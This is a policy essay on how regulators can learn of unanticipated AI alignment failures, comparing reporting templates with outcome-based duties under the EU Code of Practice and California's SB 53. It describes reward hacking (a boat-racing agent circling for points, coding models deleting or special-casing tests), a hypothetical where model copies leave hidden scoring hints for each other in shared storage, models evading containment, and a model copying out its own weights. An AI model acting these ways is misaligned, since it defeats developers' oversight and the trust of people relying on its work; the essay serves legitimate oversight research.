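# Prescriptive templates versus outcome-based duties for eliciting safety information from AI developers

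## What regulators need to learn from AI developers, and where the information gets lost

Governments that regulate advanced AI get much of their information about it from the companies that build it, and they can ask for that information in two broad ways. With a template, the regulator or a standards body fixes a set of fields in advance and every developer fills them in. With an outcome-based duty, the law requires developers to achieve a result or report a type of event, and each developer decides what to look for and what to write. Real laws mix the two, and scholars of regulation use finer categories. The choice matters most for failures nobody anticipated. A regulator cannot write a field for a problem it has never thought of, and a developer under an outcome-based duty may not look for that problem either.

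### Why developers know more

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the field published in February 2026, lists training data, safety problems found during development, and internal test results as things that developers know and outsiders often do not. Leading companies also have in-house models that are more capable than any they offer the public. Outsiders can't rebuild a frontier model to check a company's account of it, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of the secrecy has decent reasons, such as security and protecting trade secrets, but regulators still lack the information.

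Once a model is on sale, outsiders can learn more about it from user complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only inside its own company produces none of this information. Such models often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, for instance to change code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper contrast AI oversight with that of nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and of medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. In AI law, the heavier duties mostly start at release.

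A regulator can narrow the information gap about a known hazard by asking. If officials worry that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, they can demand the results of tests for that. But they don't know what to ask about an unpredicted failure, and often the developer couldn't have told them beforehand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and no set of tests before release can cover every way it might fail. (Researchers have got harmful requests past safety training just by putting them in the past tense.) So the first evidence of a new kind of failure may be an odd line in a log, or an engineer who is puzzled by a result. At that moment, the developer's advantage is mostly that its staff are in a position to notice the failure, and for an internal model nobody else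 is.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier AI law, observes that there are now documented cases of models exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission, risks that were hypothetical a year earlier.

### Alignment failures and how to describe them

An alignment failure occurs when a model pursues something its developer or user did not intend. This is different from a model lacking the ability to do a task or faithfully helping a criminal. Reward hacking is the easiest alignment failure to picture. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule determines the reward for each attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that earned reward. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning high reward without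 completing the intended task.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the classic example from 2016. Researchers trained an AI agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and used the in-game score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon with three targets and circled there, knocking them over each time they reappeared, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race.

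Coding models do much the same thing. They are often rewarded for passing tests, which only approximates a correct fix. A model can delete the tests, write special cases for the test inputs, or make the program exit early with a success status.

An unanticipated failure is one that no field, risk category or planned test had named before it occurred, so whether a failure counts as unanticipated depends on the date. The circling boat surprised the people who trained it, but anyone drafting a form now could include a box for reward hacking. That box might still miss the next variant. *Coding or Cheating?* investigates agents that search their working environment for the finished solution instead of reasoning their way to one. A reviewer who took reward hacking to mean "deleted tests" could easily miss this behavior.

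A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Many unanticipated alignment failures, if caught early, will be near misses or milder still. The CoastRunners failure, for example, harmed no one. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, though other high-risk industries track them as part of routine monitoring. They also found that definitions of an AI "incident" differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes "near harm" events, while the EU AI Act's term "serious incident" covers essentially only harm that has happened.

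A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, though each law sets its own threshold. California's SB 53 (2025) sets it at training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on "large" developers, those whose group took in over $500 million in the previous year. A model report is the document in which a developer describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards. Published versions are often called system cards, and California allows developers to include its required disclosures in them. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a model report to the EU's AI Office before they place a model on the market.

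### The stages between a failure and a regulator

Suppose a model does something its developer did not intend. Before a regulator can respond sensibly, seven things have to happen:

1. The failure occurs.
2. It leaves a trace, such as a log or a strange test result.
3. Someone notices the trace.
4. That person recognises it as important.
5. The information travels up inside the firm to whoever deals with regulators.
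6. The firm reports it.
7. The regulator understands what the report means.

Breaking the problem into stages has a precedent in the chemical industry. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) set out a seven-stage framework, based on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical facilities, to help plants find the weak stages in their own near-miss programmes. Reporting to a regulator involves more stages, because the information also has to leave the firm and make sense to someone outside it.

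Problems can go unnoticed even when they are recorded. *Process Safety Beacon*, a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, warns plant workers against relying on shift logs and instrument records to communicate near misses, because plants generate so much data that people overlook things in it. AI companies have automated monitors to search their data, but Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents occurred in running services and were presumably easier to spot than a model gaming its score.

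People can see a behaviour and still fail to recognise its importance. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 stories of AI systems surprising their makers, 16 of them newly documented. Such stories mostly circulate among researchers as cautionary tales or jokes. Probably few of these people were hiding anything. More likely, they saw something like a boat going in circles as funny or as a bug to fix, and didn't feel any urgency to write it up for others.

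Research on workplace injuries suggests how much information can be lost inside a firm. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, note that the process starts with the worker's own report, and that many workers have difficulty reporting to management. Marcum, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness*, cite estimates that the official US survey of employers misses 20% to 70% of the cases found in workers' compensation records, which are themselves incomplete. Injuries are easier to recognise than strange new model behaviours, so information about the latter should, if anything, be lost more often.

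Safety information can be lost even after a regulator receives it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, warns that overly broad reporting criteria in other fields have risked burying useful information among irrelevant reports. It also cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency would spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory incident reports.

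### Multiplying the chances

Once a failure has occurred, the chance that the regulator ends up understanding it is the product of the chances at the six remaining stages:

P(reaches regulator) = P(trace) × P(noticed) × P(recognised) × P(passed up) × P(reported) × P(understood)

Each term is the chance that information gets through that stage, given that it got through the earlier ones, so the terms can be multiplied even if the stages influence one another. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

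| Stage | Starting point | With a template | With an outcome-based duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a trace | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Noticed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Recognised as important | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Passed up inside the firm | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Reported | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Understood by the regulator | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Overall | about 8% | about 6% | about 5% |

In the invented template column, clear fields make the firm much more likely to file and the regulator more likely to understand what it reads. But staff look for what is on the form and miss more of what isn't, so the overall chance falls from 8% to 6%. In the invented duty column, the firm searches harder, but its lawyers worry about making admissions, and the reports that do arrive come in many different formats. Each design improves two stages but does worse overall. It would be just as easy to pick numbers under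 which either one wins, so the argument has to rest on evidence about which stages a design affects and by how much.

The product can't exceed its lowest term. If the chance of noticing a failure is 0.3, only 30% of failures will reach the regulator even if every other stage works perfectly. The same absolute improvement also helps more at a weaker stage. Raising a stage from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the overall chance by a third, while raising one from 0.9 to 1.0 increases it by a ninth. A regulator whose form is already good may therefore gain more by improving a weaker stage than by refining the form.

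A single chain simplifies how information reaches regulators. Employees also blow the whistle, users complain, and SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents themselves, though these routes help least with models that are never released outside the company. The stages also affect each other. A rule that triples the number of reports may make the important one harder to find, and so lower the chance that regulators understand it.

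Repetition is the complication most relevant to unanticipated failures. If a failure has an 8% chance of getting through each time it occurs, and the occurrences are independent, it will more likely than not get through at least once in ten occurrences. But the occurrences often won't be independent. If nobody has built a monitor for a behaviour because nobody has imagined it, the tenth occurrence will get through for the same reason as the first.

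### What a reporting rule is for

How much this matters depends on why the regulator wants the reports. One aim is to compare developers, which works only if every company answers the same question in the same way. California's legislature seems to have had this partly in mind when it found that developers' voluntary reporting was uneven and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Another aim is to prove compliance, which requires answers that an official can check against the rule, such as whether the company ran its tests and published the results on time. The third is to discover hazards that the regulator did not know to ask about.

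People who write about AI reporting classify its purposes differently. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists three: raising awareness of risks, pushing developers towards better safety practice, and giving governments enough visibility to respond to new risks. Discovery belongs mostly under visibility, but if preparing a report leads a firm to find and fix a hazard, the firm benefits even if no official reads the report.

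The aims of discovering new hazards and comparing reports can conflict. Sidhu and colleagues see no consensus on what incident reports are for, and observe that different purposes call for different information. They also caution that open-ended questions with too little guidance may bring in uninformative answers, which would make hazards harder to discover. Bommasani and colleagues see merit in both approaches. They argue that if a rule defines reportable events by the damage they do, regulators can learn of new threats without listing every source of risk beforehand. They also see that standardised reports make patterns easier to detect. A new hazard could first become visible when four companies report the same small anomaly, so standard fields may help with discovery as well as comparison.

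The choice between templates and outcome-based duties for alignment failures that nobody foresaw should depend on which design gets more of them from the engineer who sees something odd to a regulator who can act on it. A template could be better for comparing developers and checking compliance but still bring fewer of these failures to the regulator's attention.

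## Four kinds of rule, and where templates and outcome-based duties fall

Most of the evidence about templates and outcome-based duties comes from older industries such as chemicals, food and pipelines. People who study those industries sort rules into more than two kinds and disagree on what to call them. In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, published a classification to clear this up. According to The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, the federal pipeline safety agency had wanted help choosing between rule designs, particularly for preventing rare disasters.

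The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* uses two distinctions to sort rules into four kinds. A rule can require either a means, such as installing a valve, or an end, such as keeping pollution under a limit. It can also target either a single contributor to a problem or the whole problem. US car safety standards, for example, deal separately with lighting, braking and stability, each of which is one factor in road deaths.

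| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| One component | Prescriptive rule: install a particular type of valve | Performance standard: keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level |
| The whole problem | Management-based rule: run a safety management programme and revise it at regular intervals | General duty: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

A prescriptive rule tells firms which action to take. Inspectors can check it easily, but the action may be only loosely connected to safety. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the firm, which works only if someone can measure the result. A management-based rule requires firms to search for their own hazards, plan against them and keep the plan under review. This suits problems that are hard to measure, but both the firm and the regulator need expertise. A general duty is a broad obligation to avoid the ultimate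 harm. It directly addresses what the regulator cares about, but firms face a penalty only after something has gone wrong, and they may assume that nothing will, or that bankruptcy would limit what they pay.

Everyday labels don't match these four kinds. Some officials call management-based rules "performance-based", although these rules set no level of performance and require particular steps, such as analysing risks and writing a plan. The National Academies list "performance-based regulation" under two of the four kinds, and group "outcome-based regulation" with general duties and lawsuits. A study of "outcome-based" rules might therefore be about emission limits, safety plans or liability. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Coglianese, 2019), a presentation by a law professor who sat on the National Academies committee, reported a shortage of systematic evidence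 on the advantages of the different designs.

### Templates as rules about reporting

The committee designed its grid for rules about physical safety, and rules about information fit it awkwardly. The National Academies classify a disclosure rule by its purpose, treating it as prescriptive if it is meant to inform consumers and as management-based if it is meant to make managers more aware of the harm their firm does.

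*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) draws a more useful distinction for comparing templates with outcome-based duties. When getting information out is itself the goal, a regulator can mandate the means, for instance by specifying exactly what goes on a label, or mandate the end, by requiring firms to get the information out and letting them choose how.

By this test, a template is a prescriptive rule about reporting, even if the law leaves the developer free to manage its risks however it likes. For example, a law might let each AI company choose its own tests and safeguards but require them all to describe these under the same ten headings. Although that law is flexible about engineering, it is rigid about what the regulator gets to read, which matters more when the question is whether anyone outside the company learns of a strange failure.

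### Three meanings of "outcome-based"

"Outcome-based duty" covers at least three obligations. A developer might have to meet a measured safety level, for instance that its model refuse 99% of requests for help with a weapon. This is a performance standard. A duty to report harm begins only when a harm named in the rule has happened or is imminent. A duty to report signs of risk begins when the firm learns something suggesting a serious risk, before any harm. (Strictly, filing a report is an action, so the two reporting duties don't sit neatly under "ends". They count as outcome-based because an event triggers them and the firm decides what to look for and what to say.)

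These obligations each produce different information, so confusing them spoils any comparison with templates. A measured safety level gives a number for a failure that someone already knows how to measure, so it can't reveal a failure that has no test. A duty to report harm can reveal a completely unexpected failure, but only if it has hurt someone or is about to. It wouldn't have covered the boat that circled a lagoon for points, because that hurt no one. A duty to report signs of risk could cover such harmless failures, provided someone at the firm sees the danger.

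So if performance standards such as emission limits cut pollution, that is little evidence that outcome-based duties would get AI companies to report odd behaviour in training. Nor does a low number of near-miss reports under a harm-reporting law count against a duty that starts before harm occurs, since the law didn't require companies to report near misses.

### One failure under six rules

Suppose a company is training a coding model that it plans to release in four months. Thousands of copies of the model attempt tasks at once, and all of them can write to a shared storage folder. An engineer notices that some copies have begun saving short messages there with hints about how the scoring program works, and that other copies read the messages and score higher. Nobody intended this, and no existing form or planned test covers it. The engineer clears the folder, gives each copy its own storage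 and carries on.

It might be a storage bug with an odd side effect, or the model might be learning to use channels its developer doesn't watch, which would be much more worrying in a more capable successor. The table applies an invented rule of each design to this case.

| Design | Invented rule | What the developer writes about the messages | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Complete fields on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Nothing, unless someone decides they belong under loss of control | Just before release, in four months |
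| Performance standard | The model must evade monitoring in fewer than 1 in 10,000 test runs | A pass or fail figure, which reflects the messages only if the test counts them as evasion | After the test |
| Management-based rule | Search every training run for hazards, record them and update the safety plan | An entry in the company's hazard log, and perhaps a new check on shared storage | Within days, but the regulator may not see it until an inspection |
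| General duty | Do not expose the public to serious harm from your models | Nothing | Only if a later harm leads to an investigation |
| Duty to report harm | Report any death, serious injury or major damage within 15 days | Nothing | Never, on these facts |
| Duty to report signs of risk | Report anything suggesting a serious risk within 15 days of learning of it | A description in the company's own words, if someone judges that the messages suggest a serious risk | Within 15 days |

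Part of the problem with the template is timing. The people filling it in four months later will probably work from the final test results, and the engineer will have fixed the folder long before then. A tighter deadline would help with that, but the template would still have no field for the messages.

The management-based rule pushes a company hardest to look for hazards that nobody has listed, but the company's findings can stay internal for a long time. Coglianese and Lazer describe some regulators that approve a firm's plan in advance, some that keep a copy on file, and others that read it only at an inspection or after an accident. The government learns nothing from a hazard log that no official reads, though the log may still make the model safer.

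A duty to report signs of risk gets the messages to the regulator soonest, but only if someone decides that a few text files suggest a serious risk. An engineer who thinks they are a storage bug will never raise the matter, and a lawyer who hears of it may read "serious" narrowly. Under the general duty, the messages could still come out in court. *The agents that hacked Hugging Face left notes for each other*, a blog post by the law firm Steptoe, points out that US litigants have to hand over AI agents' notes like any other relevant record.

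A template may be weak at getting an unanticipated failure reported but quite good at making the report useful once a company has decided to file one. In a real case from 2026, the forum post *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* listed what readers still needed to know, including the stage of development, what the notes said and whether they reached their intended audience. A template with a field for each would have made these gaps obvious.

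### Borderline cases

Most rules that mix designs can be classified by asking whether a developer that knows about the messages could comply fully and still leave them out.

Some forms end with an "anything else" box. If the developer may leave the box empty, it can omit evidence of a serious risk, and the form is still a template. If the instructions require the developer to enter anything suggesting a serious risk, the box is a duty to report signs of risk, even though it is part of a form. The two forms could look identical on the page. Experiments can test whether they also share a weakness, since a long series of specific fields may affect what staff think of by the time they reach the box.

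When a duty requires developers to search for hazards and record the results on a fixed form, the search falls under a management-based rule and the record under a template. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), suggest something like this for AI. Companies would plan around their own risks, with standardised documentation of a system's uses, its goals and the ways it might fail. How well this works for unexpected hazards depends on the details of the form. Blank rows under "hazards found" would have room for the messages, but a list of hazards to tick would not.

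Management-based rules also differ in how much they prescribe. According to Coglianese and Lazer, a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires little more than a comprehensive evaluation of ways to use less of them. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists eight topics that written operating procedures must address, from initial startup to equipment inspections. A rule becomes more like a template as such a list gets longer.

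Guidance can also make a flexible duty more prescriptive in practice. The Food and Drug Administration publishes non-binding advice on what a food safety plan might contain, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may come to treat such advice as binding. If a duty to report signs of risk came with an annex of twelve examples, developers might, after a few years, report mostly those twelve things. Performance standards can also leave firms less choice than they appear to. As Coglianese notes in a presentation, if firms currently have only one way to achieve a required result, the standard gives them no more freedom than a prescriptive rule would.

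### The two arguments

The case for templates goes roughly like this:

1. Companies fill in a compulsory field more reliably than they volunteer information. Comparing what developers write with and without a form bears on this.
2. Officials can spot an empty field quickly, so even a small agency can enforce a template. The relevant evidence is inspection and compliance records from other industries.
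3. When every company answers the same questions, officials can see patterns that no single company could. Cases where a regulator found a new hazard in routine filings would support this.
4. A fixed list of fields doesn't make staff much worse at noticing what isn't on the list. Experiments with checklists and forms test this directly.
5. Many unanticipated failures leave a mark in a field meant for something else, such as an odd test score. Researchers could check by rereading reports filed before a failure became known.

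So templates bring more unanticipated failures to regulators than outcome-based duties do.

Reliable answers and easy enforcement would mostly help with failures that the form already covers. For other failures, the argument for templates depends on two claims: that lists don't narrow attention much, and that unexpected failures show up in fields meant for other things. In the example, the model's scores might have jumped after the messages appeared. If a field recorded the jump and an official asked about it, the template would have worked, though with a good deal of luck.

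The case for outcome-based duties rests on different facts:

1. A regulator can't write a field for a failure that nobody has imagined. This follows from the definition, but the history of official forms shows how long a new field takes to appear once the failure is known.
2. The developer's staff are usually the first people in a position to see such a failure. Records of who discovered past failures bear on this.
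3. A duty defined by results or signs of risk makes firms search more widely than a form would. Studies of firms before and after they came under such duties are the obvious test.
4. Firms report what they find even when reporting is costly. Researchers can compare official reports with incidents that came to light in other ways.
5. Officials can make sense of reports that arrive in different formats. Agencies that already receive free-form accounts can supply the evidence.

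So outcome-based duties bring more unanticipated failures to regulators than templates do.

Some writing on AI law supports the point about missing fields. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) criticises the EU AI Act's documentation duties as generic. For example, a developer must record known bias risks in its training data, but probably couldn't predict how a bank's use of the model would create different risks in Frankfurt and in London. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI policy, favours principles-based requirements that leave companies largely free to choose how to meet them. It proposes that companies provide "relevant information" to regulators, which again would leave the developer to decide whether a folder of messages is relevant.

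The most doubtful premise seems to be that firms report costly findings. Coglianese and Lazer observe that a food plant gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find, especially if it would be expensive to fix. A firm's expertise is most valuable for finding hazards that outsiders would miss, which are also the easiest for it to conceal.

### When management-based rules suit a problem

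A management-based rule requires a process, so it is neither a template nor, strictly, an outcome-based duty. It may still be the best way to make developers search for surprises. According to Coglianese and Lazer, it has an advantage over the alternatives when outcomes are hard to measure and firms vary. If officials can measure the outcome cheaply, they can set a performance standard and let firms find the cheapest way to meet it. If firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable, officials can work out one good method and prescribe it. When neither approach works well, there is a strong case for making firms do the analysis themselves.

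Unanticipated alignment failures clearly meet the condition about measurement, since nobody can count failures that haven't been defined. It is less obvious that frontier developers vary enough, because there are only a few of them and they train broadly similar models. But Coglianese and Lazer also count change over time as variation, and a method that officials prescribed for last year's training runs could easily miss what matters in this year's.

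Coglianese and Crum reach the same conclusion for AI as a whole. They argue that lawmakers should think of AI rules as leashes, which allow movement but need a person holding the other end, rather than as guardrails, which suit a road whose route is known. Under their proposal, companies would identify risks, act on them, check the results and revise their plans, and regulators could inspect the records. They would allow some prescriptive rules for well-understood dangers. For example, a chatbot might have to give crisis line details when a user asks for self-harm instructions.

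Much of their evidence concerns the range of AI uses, from self-driving cars to hiring software. This supports flexible rules in general but is less informative about strange behaviour inside a single training run. They touch on alignment when they distinguish a dog trained to bite from one trained badly and one that refuses to obey. They think management-based rules may often be the only practical option for harms that are hard to specify or even hidden, because such rules push firms to look for a broad range of problems.

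Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues that regulation built on risk management can't prevent harm from outcomes that nobody could forecast, as HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* reports. That seems right, at least the first time a failure occurs. Reporting demands less than prevention, because a company that didn't foresee the messages can still notice them if someone reads its logs.

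Firms also need a reason to look. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm compares the expected payoff from acting on a plan, E(M), with the cost of planning, C, and the expected penalty for not planning, P. It plans if

E(M) − C > −P

Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change that saves it $1 million. Then E(M) is $100,000, and the firm will plan even without a penalty if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning uncovers a change that benefits only the public, which the regulator will force the firm to make at a cost of $2 million. E(M) falls to 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or −$100,000, and the firm would rather not plan. If planning costs $50,000, the firm will plan only if the expected penalty for not planning exceeds $150,000.

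An AI developer that had to pause training every time it reported something odd would have a similar reason not to read its logs. A duty to report signs of risk could therefore lead firms to find fewer of them, unless the law also requires firms to search for them and penalises those that don't.

### Telling a good plan from a bad one

Penalising a firm for a poor search requires officials who can recognise one, and US food inspectors have struggled with a similar task. In the late 1990s the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to analyse their own hazards and write plans to control them. It had inspectors in every plant, but Coglianese and Lazer report that the inspectors could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44,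 and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 were under 1% of all plants and may not have been typical. Two of the largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review every plan in their areas.

The US workplace safety agency's rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites. There are very few frontier AI developers, so a regulator would have far fewer plans to read and could study each company closely. But while a microbiologist can compare a meat plant's plan with a list of known bacteria, nobody has such a list for unanticipated alignment failures. A plan may look complete only because its author and its reviewer overlooked the same risks.

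Coglianese and Crum accept that without auditing, firms may go through the motions. In an earlier essay in The Regulatory Review, *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese wrote that even firms that start out serious may let their risk management turn into routine paperwork.

Officials might do better to judge a firm's effort than its plan. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that, if a firm would willingly act on what it finds, it may be enough to check how much money and effort it spent, for example by asking whether it hired people with the right training and studied the causes of hazards. For an AI developer, that could mean checking who reads the training logs, how many hours they spend on it and what happens to results that nobody can explain. Officials could also ask for a list of the past year's unexpected results, since a company that had trained several frontier models and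 recorded none probably wasn't looking very hard.

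## What AI laws and codes now ask developers to report

As of December 2026, rules in the EU and California require AI developers to do some searching, fill in some forms and report some events, but neither requires them to submit a list of unexpected results. Similar laws in New York and Illinois start to apply on January 1, 2027. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary scheme.

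### The EU's duties

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The term covers risks that are specific to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Developers must test these models, protect them from theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

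The Act gives little detail about how to assess risks or what to put in an incident report. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies that detail for companies that sign it. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups named on the Code's safety chapter.

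The part of the Code closest to a pure template is the Model Documentation Form, in a separate chapter on transparency. It asks for basic facts about a model, such as its architecture, training data, computing power and energy use, which make models easier to compare. But a developer whose model had left hints for other copies of itself in a shared folder, as in the earlier example, could complete the form without mentioning the hints.

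### A fixed list and a search

The safety chapter of the Code starts with four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

It pairs this list of four risks with a search, in which the developer lists other risks the model could pose, under five broad headings such as public health and society as a whole. The developer must consider what it knows about this model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which risks are systemic. For each one it judges systemic, it writes scenarios, runs tests, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The four listed risks work like fields in a template, while the search is a management-based rule.

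The fixed list is worded broadly enough to cover most alignment failures. The Code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it mentions deception, power-seeking and misalignment with human intent as ways this could happen. A longer list of possible sources of risk, which the Code calls non-exhaustive, includes models "colluding" with each other. A reviewer who heard about the messages in the shared folder would therefore have a heading to put them under, but a heading this broad gives an engineer little idea of what to look for.

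The Code's most direct provision for surprises requires developers to include open-ended tests "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", so they must look for things that nobody has listed. However, this testing is part of analysing a risk that the developer has already identified. A team studying cyberattacks has to run open-ended tests related to cyberattacks, and a behaviour that fits none of the identified risks could be missed because no team is responsible for it. The breadth of "loss of control" probably helps, since it gives somebody a reason to look at almost any strange behaviour.

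The Code also has developers set something like performance standards for themselves. For each of the four listed risks, they define measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They must define the tiers by what the model can do, but may also consider its tendencies. This approach suits cyberattacks better than alignment failures, because a model can start doing something nobody intended without reaching a new level of ability.

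### What goes into the EU's model report

The Code prescribes in some detail what signatories must put in the Safety and Security Model Report that they send to the EU's AI Office:

- how the developer built the model, how it differs from the developer's other models, and how people have used it, including to develop or oversee other models
- how the developer intends the model to behave, including its principles, the requests it should refuse and its standing instructions
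- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail
- the results of the risk assessment and relevant tests, with a description of the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators
- how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months

Officials can compare an alignment failure with the statement of intended behaviour. But no item requires developers to list the occasions when the model departed from that behaviour, and they have to mention a departure only if it bears on a systemic risk.

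One requirement could reveal a surprise that nobody at the company has recognised. For each relevant test, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for many more. If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of a test's runs, the chance that *n* random samples include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Five samples have about a 41% chance of including a behaviour that appears in one run in ten, but only a 5% chance of including one that appears in one run in a hundred. If the office asked for 200 samples, the chance of including the rarer behaviour would rise to 87%. An official would still have to read the samples and notice what was odd about them. Because the samples come from tests, they wouldn't include messages that the model left during training.

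The report also has a compulsory open-ended section, where developers must tell the AI Office what it needs to know to understand whether the model materially changes the overall picture of systemic risk. One of the examples is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read. A developer that knew of such a change couldn't omit it and still comply, so this section imposes a duty to report signs of risk.

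The timing is less helpful, because a company could use a model internally for months before it has to send the AI Office the report. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and files an interim version. The company must run lighter tests at set points during development, but the AI Office gets the results only if the company includes them in the report.

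After release, developers must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" their case for the model's safety. Examples include a near miss, a change in the model's tendencies, and a near miss involving a similar model. The last example is valuable because one company's published near miss could make competitors reconsider their own models. This is also a duty to report signs of risk, but it is slow, because the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update and then five business days to share it. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

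### Serious incidents in the EU

The Code sets firm deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and it is enough for the developer to suspect that a causal link is reasonably likely.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
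| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

These are mostly duties to report harm. The important exception is the duty to report cybersecurity breaches, which applies even if no one is hurt. For example, a model might copy its own weights out of secure storage, which would be a very serious alignment failure. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves, so anyone who has them can run the model. The developer would have five days to report the breach, even if it recovered the copy within the hour.

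A near miss doesn't trigger an incident report. A developer includes data on near misses only as background in a report on a serious incident, when it has detected a pattern that seems connected to that incident.

Once an incident has triggered the duty, the Code switches to something close to a template. Developers must supply nine items, and any official form would need at least these fields:

1. the start and end dates
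2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the available material on the model's role
6. the company's response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis
9. any connected patterns found through monitoring

The initial report covers the first seven items. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a complete report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If it doesn't know something yet, it must record that, so officials can tell missing information from information that doesn't exist.

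The Code's preamble also warns that by the time a developer learns of a serious incident, the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten, and gives this as a reason to keep records beforehand. It adds that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may slightly reassure a company's lawyers, although a statement in a voluntary code probably wouldn't bind a court hearing a claim for damages.

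### California's published documents

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) is much shorter than the EU Code and leaves more decisions to developers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe its approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while enabling government bodies to check their claims.

Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they approach ten topics. These include the thresholds they use to spot dangerous capabilities, how they secure unreleased models, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and how they manage risks from using their own models internally. This is a management-based rule, because the law sets the topics and the company writes the content, which it must then comply with.

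Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report follows a template with seven basic items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns how the model fails. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their framework.

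Most of the safety content therefore depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
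- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would, if a human did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evade the control of its developer or user

Evading control covers many alignment failures in principle, but the risk must be "foreseeable". Read literally, the definition excludes a risk that nobody could have foreseen until someone finds evidence of it. A company's assessments could therefore meet the law's requirements while missing the failure entirely.

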